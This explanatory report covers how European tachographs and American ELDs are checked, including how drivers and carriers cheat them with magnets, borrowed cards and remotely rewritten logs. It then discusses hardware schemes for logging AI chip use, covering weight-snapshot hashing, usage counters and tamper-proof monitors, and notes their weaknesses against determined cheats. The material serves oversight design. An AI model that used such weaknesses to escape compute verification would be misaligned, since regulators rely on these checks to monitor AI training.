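The speed reading is especially useful for detecting magnets. If a truck passes at 80 km/h while its tachograph reports 0, something is wrong, unless the truck has just pulled out of a parking place.

Under the Commission's rules, the radio link is a "pre-filter" for choosing which trucks to stop, and it does not replace the inspection. One reason is privacy, since the tachograph may send only what officers need for that choice and not the driver's identity. The data are also not enough to prove an offence. Tampering or a flat battery may have caused a power cut, and the limits on hours apply to a specific driver, but the message does not include the driver's identity. Officers therefore have to confirm any suspicion after they stop the truck.

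Covering or disconnecting the antenna is an offence. But trucks with older tachographs have no antenna, so an officer who gets no response can't tell from that alone whether anyone has tampered with the equipment.

Italian police who use remote reading stop only the vehicles that the system flags, trans.info reports. This spares many honest drivers a delay, but it also helps the most skilled cheats avoid inspection. A driver using a friend's card has a valid card in the slot, and a tachograph with altered software could send a message with no warnings in it. Officers would miss both if they never stopped trucks at random.

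### From the control card to the workshop

Once the truck has stopped, the officer puts a control card into the vehicle unit and downloads the data from the unit and the driver's card. Comparing the two exposes a driver who takes out the card when a break is due, keeps driving, and puts it back 45 minutes later. The card then has a gap that could pass for a break, but the unit has recorded 45 minutes of driving without a card. In Commercial Motor's *Drivers' hours falsification* (2017), the transport solicitor Andrew Woolfall called this the most common tachograph offence.

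Carriers could find this trick themselves, since they must download the unit's data every 90 days. But Woolfall noted that the law did not require them to analyse the data, and many didn't.

Officers need outside evidence when the card and the unit agree on a false story. The sources they use vary by country, according to *Monitoring and Metering*:

- **Tolls:** Italian authorities use the times at which trucks pass motorway toll booths to prosecute drivers whose average speed was too high. Some drivers respond by parking just before the booth until enough time has passed.
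- **Cameras:** British authorities compare a sample of recorded journeys with sightings from number-plate cameras. If the two differ, they look more closely at the carrier.
- **Business records:** Dutch inspectors prefer to visit the carrier and examine its delivery papers, timesheets and fuel records.

British examiners also ask for vehicle-tracking data, which many carriers collect to get cheaper insurance. Much of this evidence is unavailable to an officer at the roadside, and carriers can make it harder to get. A firm working between France and the Netherlands, for example, can keep its papers in a French depot, where Dutch inspectors have no access.

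If the officer suspects a hidden device, a workshop can test the tachograph. Trans.info's *Lorry 'rested' while driving* describes a Spanish case from 2026 that followed these steps. Officers of the Guardia Civil, Spain's national police force for rural areas and main roads, saw a truck moving on the N-525 near Santiago de Compostela. They stopped it, read the tachograph and found that it had recorded rest while the truck was moving.

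Inspectors first suspected a technical fault, then searched the truck and found a magnet on the sensor near the gearbox. They sent the truck to an authorised technical centre, where a test showed that the magnet made the tachograph record rest while the truck was moving. The tachograph worked normally without the magnet, which ruled out a fault in the device. Investigators reported both the driver and the carrier's manager for suspected forgery.

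The officers had unusually good evidence from outside the recording device because they had watched the truck move. If they had found it parked an hour later, after the driver had removed the magnet, they would have had to look for traces in the stored data, such as an impossible change of speed.

### The American check

An American driver shows the inspector the log on the ELD's display and then sends the file. Appendix A lets vendors design the ELD to send the file either over the internet, by web service or email, or directly to the inspector, by USB or Bluetooth. The inspector opens it in eRODS, the government's review software.

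This software sorts large amounts of log data quickly. An inspector who knows it well can see every use of the personal-use setting at a glance, according to a compliance consultant quoted in Overdrive's *'Man v. machine' comes to the roadside*. It therefore works well against drivers who mark paid trips as personal, but much less well if someone has rewritten the log before the software receives it.

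In *How inspectors are catching remote ELD cheats*, Dills describes a stop in Tennessee. State trooper Freddy Hart pulled over a small truck with no sleeper berth, but the log on the display showed several 10-hour rests in a sleeper berth. The log was blank for the day before the inspection. By the time Hart had transferred the file to the government's system, the log looked completely different. The driver said he did not know why and suggested that someone in the office had changed it. Hart had not documented the first version, so he could not prove a violation.

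When a truck drives past a Wisconsin weigh station without stopping, officers catch up with it and have its log sent to the government's system before they escort it back to be weighed and inspected. This gives them the original log in case it is changed later. Sometimes the log has changed completely by the end of the inspection, and the difference between the two versions is evidence of tampering. Tennessee's troopers now photograph the display and rely on their body cameras for the same reason.

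European officers have less need of such precautions, because a carrier's office can't rewrite a tachograph's signed data during a check.

### When a false log takes a driver off the road

CVSA, the inspectors' alliance, updates its out-of-service criteria on 1 April each year. The 2026 version added a condition for tampering with an ELD, "making it impossible to determine what events have occurred" (CVSA, 2026). The condition applies to truck and bus drivers.

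An inspection bulletin that took effect on the same day explains how to treat the different cases. Lockridge (2026), in *CVSA Issues New Inspection Guidance on ELD Tampering, False Logs*, summarises it:

| What the inspector can establish | Section of the rules cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When the false entry occurred, and the driver is now within the limits | 395.8(e)(1) | The driver may continue |
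| When the false entry occurred, and the driver is now over the limits | 395.8(e)(1) | Out of service until the driver may legally drive again |
| That someone has tampered with the log, but not when the driver really drove | 395.8(e)(2) | Out of service for 10 consecutive hours |

Suppose a driver reaches the 11-hour limit, switches the device to personal use and hauls the load for another three hours. The log is false, but it still shows when the truck moved, so the inspector can work out how much rest the driver needs.

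If someone has rewritten the whole log, the inspector can't tell when the driver last slept, so the out-of-service order gives the driver a full daily rest, whatever happened before. *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders* (Dills, 2026) quotes Jeremy Disbrow, CVSA's roadside inspection specialist, as saying of such logs that "the entire thing is a work of fiction."

The criteria are meant to take drivers who are an imminent danger off the road, so a driver who falsified an earlier day's log but has since rested can be cited and still drive away.

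### Why fabricated logs are hard to recognise

The bulletin's main example came from Oregon's transport department. A log showed a driver off duty in Tolleson, Arizona, from 9 p.m. on 10 August 2024. The inspector found a receipt for fuel bought on 11 August in Strafford, Missouri, 1,304 miles away. The log dated this fuel stop 8 August. Someone had moved the record back three days, so the driver seemed to have finished the trip and rested. The change concealed almost 21 hours of driving.

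The log contained a plausible journey at plausible speeds because most of it came from a real journey. Only the receipt showed that the dates were wrong, so the inspector would have had little reason to doubt the log without it.

In a second example, a carrier created two accounts for one driver, who switched to the other whenever the first ran out of hours. The carrier got round the ban on duplicate accounts by changing one digit of the licence number and the case of a letter. An inspector would notice this only by comparing the account with the licence character by character.

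Disbrow said in Transport Topics' *CVSA to Enforce New ELD-Tampering Out-of-Service Rule April 1* that people who alter logs typically change all the positions and times and leave no sign of an edit. Some also forge electronic supporting documents to match, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering*. A forged delivery paper can fool an inspector who checks only what the carrier supplies, but it is harder to make the altered log agree with a paper receipt forgotten in the cab or a toll record held by someone else.

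A driver's appearance can sometimes give an inspector reason to doubt the log. Overdrive's *Roadcheck* gives the example of a driver with bloodshot eyes and a half-empty energy drink whose log shows that he has just got out of bed. The inspector then has reason to look for receipts, though the driver may have slept badly during a legal rest. In the same article, Anthony Cattabriga, a New Hampshire police sergeant, admits that "we're behind the curve on this".

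Overdrive's *Are inspectors missing an easy way to catch HOS cheats* reports the view that even masked edits leave signs that inspectors could find if they really wanted to. Results from different states partly support this. Oregon had concentrated on tampering for more than two years when it ordered 283 drivers off the road for it between 1 April and 17 May 2026, Overdrive reports. Yet roughly half of all states recorded fewer than 10 such violations in the first two months, according to *How troopers tackle remote ELD manipulation, 'chameleon' operations* (Dills, 2026).

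Cheating is unlikely to vary that much between states, since the same trucks cross many of them. Training probably explains more of the difference. Oregon and Arizona refuse to describe their methods, which keeps cheats from adapting but prevents outsiders from judging how reliable the methods are.

Counts of violations can also overstate the number of drivers caught. Arizona recorded 281 tampering violations in only 115 inspections (Overdrive, *Arizona logs 281 ELD-cheat OOS violations from just 115 driver inspections*). Oregon's total is almost the same but counts drivers, so Oregon caught more than twice as many people as Arizona.

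### How much do inspectors check?

EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) puts the average for 2021 and 2022 at 4.7%, or 111.7 million working days. Romania checked 21.3% and Malta 0.5%. Malta was one of six countries that missed the minimum, along with Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania and Slovenia.

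One check can cover several weeks of a driver's records, so the percentage of days checked is different from the percentage of drivers checked. Officers checked about 3.7 million drivers at the roadside in those two years. If Europe still has the roughly 6 million drivers that the Commission counted in 2011, an average driver can expect a roadside check about once every three years. Officers can now ask for 56 days of records instead of 28, so a country could reach the 3% minimum with about half as many stops if its officers read the whole period.

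At least half of the days checked should come from visits to carriers. The actual share was 47%, up from 40% in the previous two years. The increase is useful against organised fraud because inspectors visiting a carrier can see pay records and fuel bills, which are rarely in the cab.

The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) reports that only 17,081 of the 60,040 officers involved in checks were trained to analyse digital tachographs. The number of sets of analysis equipment fell from 13,067 to 8,336 between the two reporting periods, leaving about one set for every two trained officers.

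Enforcement authorities were supposed to have radio readers by August 2024, but trans.info reported that some countries did not have them in time. At least nine of the 27 EU countries now do:

- **Germany** read one million vehicles remotely between January and October 2024, after 750,000 in the whole of 2023, according to trans.info. It announced full nationwide use in February 2025.
- **Spain** gave the Guardia Civil 30 readers in October 2024. Catalonia had already bought eight for its own police, trans.info reports.
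- **Hungary and Romania** have 45 antennas each, according to Eurowag, a company that sells software for these checks.
- **Bulgaria** had seven when it began remote checks in February 2026, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Road Transport Administration Begins Remote Tachograph Monitoring Using New Devices* (2026).
- **The Czech Republic, Finland and Sweden** also have readers, according to trans.info, and Italian police use them too.

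Remote reading can let inspectors check many more vehicles, although a reading covers far less than an inspection. At its 2024 rate, Germany was reading about 1.2 million vehicles a year. All EU countries together stopped about 1.8 million a year in 2021 and 2022.

In the United States, inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for false logs in 2025, the second most common driver violation, according to *CVSA's 2026 International Roadcheck Targets ELD Tampering During May 12-14* (Wiseman, 2026). American inspectors usually carry out roughly three million inspections a year, so they probably found a false log in about 2% of them.

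Roadcheck, CVSA's annual three-day campaign across North America, gives more exact but narrower figures. In May 2026, inspectors checked 53,271 drivers. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* reports 266 out-of-service violations for false logs (0.5%) and 146 for ELD tampering (0.3%). These counts exclude drivers who had falsified a log but were within their hours when inspectors stopped them. CVSA also announces the dates in advance, so a carrier that expects violations can keep its trucks parked.

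Both American figures measure what inspectors recognised. If most of them can't recognise a fabricated log, the true share could be much higher.

### What offenders pay

The EU grades tachograph offences by seriousness. Using a manipulation device or another person's card is in the top grade, and holding two cards of one's own is one grade lower. Countries set their own penalties, and some treat manipulation as a crime. The table includes both penalty ranges set by law and sentences from particular cases.

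| Place | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Falsifying tachograph data | Six months to three years in prison |
| Poland | Tampering with a tachograph's measurements | Three months to five years in prison |
| Italy | Forcing drivers to use magnets (one carrier) | One year, one month and 20 days in prison |
| Britain | Driving with a manipulation device | Usually a 12-month driving ban, according to Woolfall in 2017 |
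| United States | Driving with a fabricated log | 10 hours off the road; fines or criminal charges in some places |

Spain has treated false tachograph data as forgery of an official document since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020. Carriers are liable only if they took part in the fraud or knowingly allowed it. A carrier's involvement is harder to prove than the presence of a magnet on a gearbox, so the driver faces the greater legal risk even when the carrier gains more from the fraud.

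Britain's traffic commissioners can impose penalties well beyond the usual ban. In 2017, one disqualified a driver for 21 years over nine false records. Another banned a haulage company's director for two years after he admitted buying a magnet to falsify his own hours.

The American out-of-service order is mild by comparison. In the Missouri example, a false log hid almost 21 hours of driving, and the order would have kept the driver off the road for only 10. Some drivers may not stop for even that long, because police in New Hampshire document the order but do not stay to check that the driver obeys it. The order was designed to make a tired driver rest, so it is a poor deterrent for a carrier that earns money from false logs every week. The inspector's report may have a greater effect if it leads FMCSA to revoke the device.

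### Britain's roadside fines

Even a heavy penalty has little effect on a driver who leaves the country before anyone can impose it. Until March 2018, British officers could issue a fine at the roadside only for an offence in progress. If the record showed that a driver had skipped a rest the week before, the officers had to prosecute. The case reached a magistrates' court months later, and foreign drivers often did not appear.

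Britain then allowed officers to issue roadside fines for past offences found in the records, which could already be read with existing technology. The number of fines rose nearly tenfold, according to *Monitoring and Metering*, in which Anderson calls the change in the law "the real fix".

A roadside fine works on foreign drivers because the officer can hold the truck until they pay, and a driver with a load to deliver has a strong reason to pay quickly. Once the driver has gone home, a British court has to pursue them abroad, which could easily cost more than the fine is worth.

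The tenfold rise in fines shows that officers could punish many more offences, but it does not mean that drivers committed fewer. Some of the new fines must have replaced court cases, so the number of offenders punished probably rose less than the number of fines.

EU officers can fine a driver for breaking the limits on driving and rest in another country, but the European Court of Justice has ruled that they can't fine a driver for breaching the tachograph rules there. If a German officer proves that a driver used a magnet in Poland last week and also drove for too long there, the officer can punish the extra driving but not the use of the magnet. Germany can only report the use of the magnet to the country where the carrier is based and leave the penalty to that country.

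## Do the devices reduce cheating, fatigue and crashes?

A recorder could reduce the violations inspectors record, the hours drivers actually work, or crashes. Crashes matter most, but much of the evidence is about recorded violations, because inspectors already count them.

Recorded violations can fall even if nobody drives less. Suppose inspectors stop 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom have driven too long, and catch 40 of them from their paper logs. After the government requires ELDs, inspectors catch only 20. The number could have fallen because 50 of the 100 stopped driving too long and inspectors still catch 40% of the rest. It could also have fallen to 20 if all 100 still drive too long but most now pay a vendor to edit their logs.

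Even a real cut in hours might not reduce crashes by much. A driver can sleep badly during a legal rest, or drive faster to make up for lost time.

### Fewer recorded violations

American inspectors found fewer breaches of the driving, working-day or weekly limits after the mandate. The share of driver inspections that found a breach fell by about a third, from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021, according to FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023).

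The comparison has several weaknesses. The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017, so the first month already includes two weeks of it. FMCSA also relaxed some rules in 2020, which made some formerly illegal days legal. The count excludes false logs, which inspectors found in roughly 2% of inspections in 2025.

Data from the first nine months give better evidence. According to Supply Chain Dive, 6% of inspections found an hours violation before the mandate. That share fell to 3.8% while enforcement was light, then to 2.5% after strict enforcement began in April 2018. These percentages are higher than FMCSA's because they cover different offences, including false and missing logs. Violations fell at each step in enforcement, so the mandate probably caused much of the drop.

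None of these figures measures how long drivers really worked. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) notes that an ELD measures only driving time, so drivers can still record hours of waiting at a loading dock as rest.

### What FMCSA expected

In 2015, the U.S. Department of Transportation forecast that ELDs would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. From 2016 to 2021, crashes involving combination trucks (those pulling a trailer) killed about 3,300 people a year and injured about 72,000, according to the National Academies. The forecast reductions in deaths and injuries are each only about 0.8% of these totals.

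National totals vary too much to confirm or rule out a fall of 0.8%. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* (2022) found more truck crashes, injuries and deaths in 2018–2021 than in the four years before the mandate. But fatal truck crashes rose by 13% between 2020 and 2021 alone, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*.

Whether the forecast was realistic depends on how many crashes fatigue causes, and the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten:

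- OOIDA's *The Truth about ELDs* (2021), from the owner-operators' association that fought the mandate in court, uses federal data that linked fatigue to 1.4–1.8% of fatal large-truck crashes in 2011–2014.
- A federal study of 967 crashes, which the National Academies cite, associated truck driver fatigue with 13%.
- The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) reports an estimate of up to 20% for trucks and buses.

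To meet the forecast, ELDs would have to prevent half of fatigue-related deaths if fatigue plays a part in 1.6% of all deaths, but only about one in 16 if the share is 13%. The lower estimate probably misses many cases, because a driver who fell asleep has good reason not to tell the police. The 13% may overstate the potential benefit, because the investigators recorded conditions present at the time without establishing that they caused the crash. Some of those tired drivers were also within their legal hours, so an ELD would not have stopped them.

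### Small carriers started to hurry

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller published the best-known test of the mandate in the *Journal of Operations Management*. According to Walton College, they used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

The comparison group was eight large carriers that had installed ELDs years earlier. The mandate changed little for them, but they faced the same weather, traffic and economy as everyone else. If small carriers' crashes fell by 10% and the large carriers' by 8%, for example, the researchers would attribute only the difference to the mandate.

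Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours-of-service violations after the American electronic logging mandate but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

The three researchers had earlier published before-and-after figures in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (MHL News). The table shows these raw changes, which are not directly comparable with the adjusted results above.

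| Carrier | Inspections finding an intentional hours violation | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Down from 10.6% to 6.0% | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Down considerably | Up 18.6% | Up by a similar amount |
| Large carriers | Little change, from a low level | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, but not statistically significant |

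The researchers think drivers sped to make up for the income they lost when they could no longer exceed their permitted hours. If so, the rise in speeding is also indirect evidence that the ELDs shortened the working day, since someone who could still drive for 14 hours would have less reason to rush.

Hurrying could easily cancel the benefit of extra rest. In the federal crash study, driving too fast for the conditions was a factor in 22.9% of cases, and fatigue in 13%. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the researchers also suggest that drivers who were over their hours already had reason to take extra care. If so, removing those hours would prevent fewer crashes than expected.

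### How far to trust that result

An owner-operator with one truck is very different from a carrier with thousands. If demand for freight rises, the owner-operator can drive more miles, and will then have more crashes even if the risk per mile stays the same. Scott, Balthrop and Miller adjusted for total freight volume and for newly registered carriers, but neither adjustment measures how many miles the small carriers drove. The crash result is therefore less certain than the fall in hours violations.

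The rise in unsafe-driving violations could also reflect better policing. FMCSA told Congress that ELDs save officers time, which they can spend on other safety problems. Officers would have gained the most time with small carriers, because the large ones already had electronic logs. But an officer usually sees a truck speeding before looking at its log, so the time saved probably explains only part of the increase.

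Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he said that speeding violations across the industry were dramatically lower in the eight months after 1 April 2018 than in the eight months before. He credited tracking systems, often bought with ELDs, that show carriers how fast each truck is going.

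Both findings could be true, since fleet drivers slow down if their boss can see their speed, and owner-operators have no boss. Bryan's analysis is also weaker, because it has no comparison group and sets spring, summer and autumn against a period that includes a whole winter. He did not dispute the results on crashes. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, according to FreightWaves.

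Later research on road deaths, which also compared changes between groups, found that the mandate had not reduced them and might have increased them.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from before the mandate, when carriers could choose whether to use electronic recorders. FMCSA-funded research covered 11 carriers whose trucks had driven 15.6 billion miles. Trucks with the devices had 11.7% fewer crashes and about half as many hours-of-service violations. But OOIDA quotes the project's final report as finding no difference in fatigue-related crashes or in crashes serious enough to enter federal records. Such crashes are rarer, so a real effect on them would be harder to detect.

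Another reason to doubt that the devices caused the whole reduction is that crashes the truck driver could have prevented fell by only 5.1%, less than half as much as crashes overall. A device that works by keeping drivers rested should mainly prevent crashes that are the driver's fault. The equipped trucks may have had safer routes or been better managed in other ways.

The carriers in that research were also mostly large firms that had chosen the devices and could use the data to manage their drivers. A mandate mainly extends the devices to carriers that did not want them. The devices may have done little for those carriers even if they helped the large firms.

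FMCSA has not claimed to have measured a safety benefit. It told Congress in 2023 that the pandemic exemptions, the 2020 changes to the hours rules and a new drug-testing database made the effect of ELDs difficult to isolate. It still argued that better compliance reduces the risk of fatigue-related crashes. *Large trucks*, published by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, cites research linking hours violations to a higher risk of causing a crash. Limits on driving hours may well save lives, but nobody has shown that requiring ELDs did.

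### The 56% figure

Carriers that inspectors have cited for ELD tampering have a crash rate 56% higher than others, according to a report by CVSA, the inspectors' alliance. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) still described that report as forthcoming on 18 November 2026. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which carriers CVSA compared, over what period, and whether it counted crashes per truck or per mile.

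Suppose two carriers each have one crash per million miles. Each truck at the honest carrier covers 100,000 miles a year, while each truck at the other covers 156,000 because its drivers work illegal hours. The second carrier has 56% more crashes per truck, although both have the same crash rate per mile.

A gap in crashes per mile would be more worrying but still would not prove that tampering causes crashes. A carrier willing to buy false logs may also neglect its brakes and hire inexperienced drivers. The crashes may even come first, since inspectors check carriers with bad records more often and so have more chances to find a false log.

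One bias works in the opposite direction. Inspectors miss many false logs, so the group counted as honest includes undetected cheats. If tampering does lead to crashes, their presence makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

Carriers with more crashes deserve more inspections whatever the cause, so inspectors can use the figure. But it can't show whether ELDs make roads safer, because the carriers in both groups being compared generally have them.

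### Anderson's predictions and his verdict

The European debate has focused more on whether digital tachographs made cheating harder than on crashes. In his 1998 study for the British government, Anderson warned that the planned system could lead to "a large-scale breakdown in control". Brignall (1998), in *Digital tachos 'will be a cowboys' charter'*, reported the warning in the trade press, along with Anderson's concern that about 7% of the smartcards failed.

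Anderson's precedent was the tachograph's earlier change from a rotating mechanical cable to electrical pulses, when convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold. Jamming the old cable tended to break it, but a driver could interrupt the pulses with a piece of wire.

He recalls in the chapter *Monitoring and Metering* that when he revisited the subject in 2007, he found he had mostly predicted the problems correctly. The table compares his warnings with the chapter's 2020 account.

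| Warning in 1998 | What he described in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Criminals would forge smartcards on a large scale | Drivers borrowed genuine cards or obtained duplicates |
| Drivers would destroy the data on their cards and call it an accident | Drivers did this with an electric current |
| Investigators would miss the detailed speed history on paper charts | Inspectors lost their "feel" for a suspicious chart, and often the evidence of a truck's route |
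| Paper and digital devices would coexist for perhaps 15 years | The changeover took 14 years, and carriers could split a driver's day between the two |
| Control might break down | Going digital was no improvement |

His most dramatic prediction, the mass forgery of cards, does not appear in the 2020 account. The chain of certificates made forged cards hard to pass off as genuine, so cheats tampered with the sensor and used other people's cards instead. Designers may also have avoided some dangers because he pointed them out before the specification was finished.

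Anderson concluded that Europe had needed more enforcement, not new technology. He had made a similar argument in 1998 about Britain, which had proportionally fewer fatal accidents involving heavy vehicles than any other EU country, although its drivers worked longer weeks than average. He attributed this to tight enforcement. But Britain also had some of the safest roads in Europe for other vehicles, so the comparison is weak. The legal change of 2018 is better evidence, because roadside fines then rose nearly tenfold without any new device.

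Anderson estimated in 1998 that uniformly strict control might save several hundred lives a year across the EU, and that a breakdown of control might cause about as many extra deaths. That was enough to justify a proper evaluation, but he found in 2020 that nobody had collected comparable fraud figures for paper and digital tachographs. He relied instead on officials, who thought that impossible journeys were about as easy to spot as before but that the tampering devices behind them were harder to find.

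His verdict is an informed opinion, not a measurement. It compares digital tachographs with the paper ones of the 1990s, but fraud with paper charts was becoming more sophisticated then and would probably have continued to. It also predates version 2 of the smart tachograph and most remote roadside checks.

Paper and digital tachographs were in use on the same roads for well over a decade. Authorities could have stopped a random sample of trucks with each type and sent them all to a workshop for a thorough examination. Comparing the tampering rates would have shown fairly well whether digital tachographs reduced tampering. The opportunity has mostly passed because paper charts are now largely gone from international transport.

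The European Commission has been more supportive of technical improvements, backing a second source of motion data and two versions of the smart tachograph. But it admitted in 2011 that it had no hard data on how common the different types of fraud were.

Its regular enforcement statistics can't fill that gap, because they count only the offences that officers detect. Some countries check a far larger share of drivers' working days than others, so a difference in detected offences between them would be weak evidence of a difference in how their drivers behave. A fall over time wouldn't prove that the devices worked either, because fraud could have become better hidden, as the Dutch inspectorate ILT suspected of its own figures.

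### What the devices cost

In 2015, FMCSA forecast that the American mandate would cost about $1.84 billion a year and produce benefits of $3.01 billion. (The 2023 report to Congress gives these amounts in millions, evidently by mistake.) The cost included equipment and bringing drivers into compliance with the limits. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the trucking industry put the cost at roughly $2 billion and said that small carriers were hit hardest.

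FMCSA forecast that about four-fifths of the mandate's benefits, or $2.4 billion, would come from less paperwork. By its figures, the mandate would be worth more than it cost even if it prevented no crashes.

Those savings are worth less to a driver than to an economist. FMCSA valued them at $809 a year per driver:

- $558 for the time drivers spend filling in logs
- $65 for the time they spend sending logs to the office
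- $144 for clerical work
- $42 for paper logbooks.

More than three-quarters of the total is the driver's own time. Drivers paid only by the mile earn nothing extra by finishing the log three and a half minutes sooner, unless they spend that time driving.

FMCSA's *Hours of Service (HOS) of Drivers Regulations* (2025) gives median prices of $350 for a device and $30 a month for the vendor's service, and allows $150 for installation. At those prices, an owner-operator would pay $860 in the first year and $360 in each later year. The agency estimates that ELDs cost $1.61 billion a year for the 4.45 million drivers who use them, nearly all of it in monthly fees. These fees also give vendors a reason to keep dishonest customers happy.

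ELDs have not eliminated record-keeping work either. FMCSA estimates that drivers spend 35.6 million hours a year on their logs and carriers spend another 17.8 million checking them. Recording drivers' hours costs about $3.5 billion a year, including this labour, the devices and backup logbooks.

Drivers also lose privacy. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the mandate to a law requiring everyone to carry a phone, because almost any phone on sale also has a camera and satellite positioning. Similarly, carriers that had to buy an ELD often got a broader driver-monitoring system with it. But FMCSA reports that many drivers have told it ELDs stopped dispatchers from pushing them to break the limits, though this evidence is anecdotal.

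### Racing a fixed clock

The American 14-hour window keeps running while a driver waits to load. Most long-distance drivers earn nothing for that time, according to the National Academies, so they lose both pay and legal driving time when there is a delay.

Suppose a driver comes on duty at 06:00, spends six hours waiting and loading, and sets off at 12:00 on a 520-mile trip. The driver must stop driving by 20:00. At an average of 60 mph, the truck would arrive at 20:40, 40 minutes past the limit. At 65 mph, it would arrive exactly on time. With a paper log, the driver could have kept to 60 mph and written that the day began at 07:00. An ELD makes the start time harder to falsify, so driving faster becomes the easier way to finish the trip.

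Parking adds to the pressure. Paper logs recorded time in 15-minute steps, while an ELD tracks it to the second, as the owner-operators' magazine Land Line points out. A driver who must stop by 20:00 and reaches a full truck stop at 19:50 has ten minutes to find another space. FMCSA has put more than $300 million into truck-parking grants since April 2025, according to its *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026).

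Many drivers think the mandate tackled the wrong problem. They blame long waits and low pay, according to Karen Levy, a sociologist who interviewed truckers for a book on surveillance in the industry (Truckers News, *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*). Paying drivers for waiting would weaken the incentive to hurry without changing the recorder, but no randomised trial has tested how different ways of paying truck drivers affect safety.

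European drivers also face daily limits, but they have less scope to make up time by speeding, because their tachographs record speed and EU law requires speed limiters on heavy trucks. The American authorities have withdrawn a proposal for limiters, saying that trucks moving more slowly than the surrounding traffic are a hazard. FMCSA is instead running two pilot programmes to test whether giving drivers more control over their schedules improves safety.

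## How good a model are these mandates for logging the use of AI chips?

Developers train the largest AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The amount of computing used gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be, so lawmakers have begun to base rules on it. The EU AI Act places extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

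The developer supplies that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up an independent technical way to check such figures. AI rules therefore rely on self-reporting, roughly as American trucking rules did when drivers kept paper logbooks.

A usage log on AI chips could record how many operations each chip performed and when, or keep traces of the model it was training. A regulator could use the log to find training runs that a company had not declared, and countries that had agreed to limit training could use it to check each other's compliance.

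As with driving hours, the limit applies to a total. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at full speed, 1,000 of them would take 116 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. Each chip's log would show only a thousandth of the total, so inspectors would have to know which chips had worked together and whether any logs were missing.

### Snapshots of a model in training

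Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made the original proposal, in which chips log pieces of the model itself. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The scheme would work like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit's calculations assume that this happens about once every ten days.
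2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the weights. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The owner stores the copy.
3. The owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
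5. The owner must produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. The two sides then test whether that training would really have led to those weights, possibly on computers that both trust.

A false training transcript would be much harder to invent than a false driving record, because it would have to lead to the exact weights on the chip, while a driving record only has to look believable. Shavit considers it plausible that no owner could invent such a transcript, but has not proved it. Nobody yet has a test that is both secure and efficient enough for the largest models.

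AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. The log could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the owner had let inspectors monitor.

### Meters, licences and guarantee processors

Two American reports from 2024, both summarised by Ansari, looked at building controls into the chips. Aarne and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Even if the firms had started at once, this would have taken until some time between 2029 and 2032.

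The other report, by Kulp and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, pointed out that the H100 already counts its own operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use. A regulator could adapt those counters and add a maximum set by a licence. In a related scheme, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal performance.

Existing counters are the cheapest starting point, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. ELDs have a similar weakness because they depend on data from an engine computer that wasn't designed to produce evidence.

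In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which is closer to a tachograph's vehicle unit. A second processor sits in a sealed enclosure and monitors every instruction and all the data passing in or out of the AI chip. It can sign a statement of how much computing the chip did, or of what it did not do, without revealing the model. If someone forces the enclosure open, the device wipes its secret keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

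Inspectors could retrofit the device to existing chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Nobody has established how much it would slow the chips down. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work but accepted that early versions might have to be less secure.

A different design by Petrie spreads about 10,000 small circuits across the chip, each of which stops working unless it receives fresh authorisation. Each circuit would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough for a circuit that must also withstand attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

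When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against a physical attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that ordinary computers already contain many of the necessary components, but that protecting them against tampering needs more research.

### Knowing where a chip is

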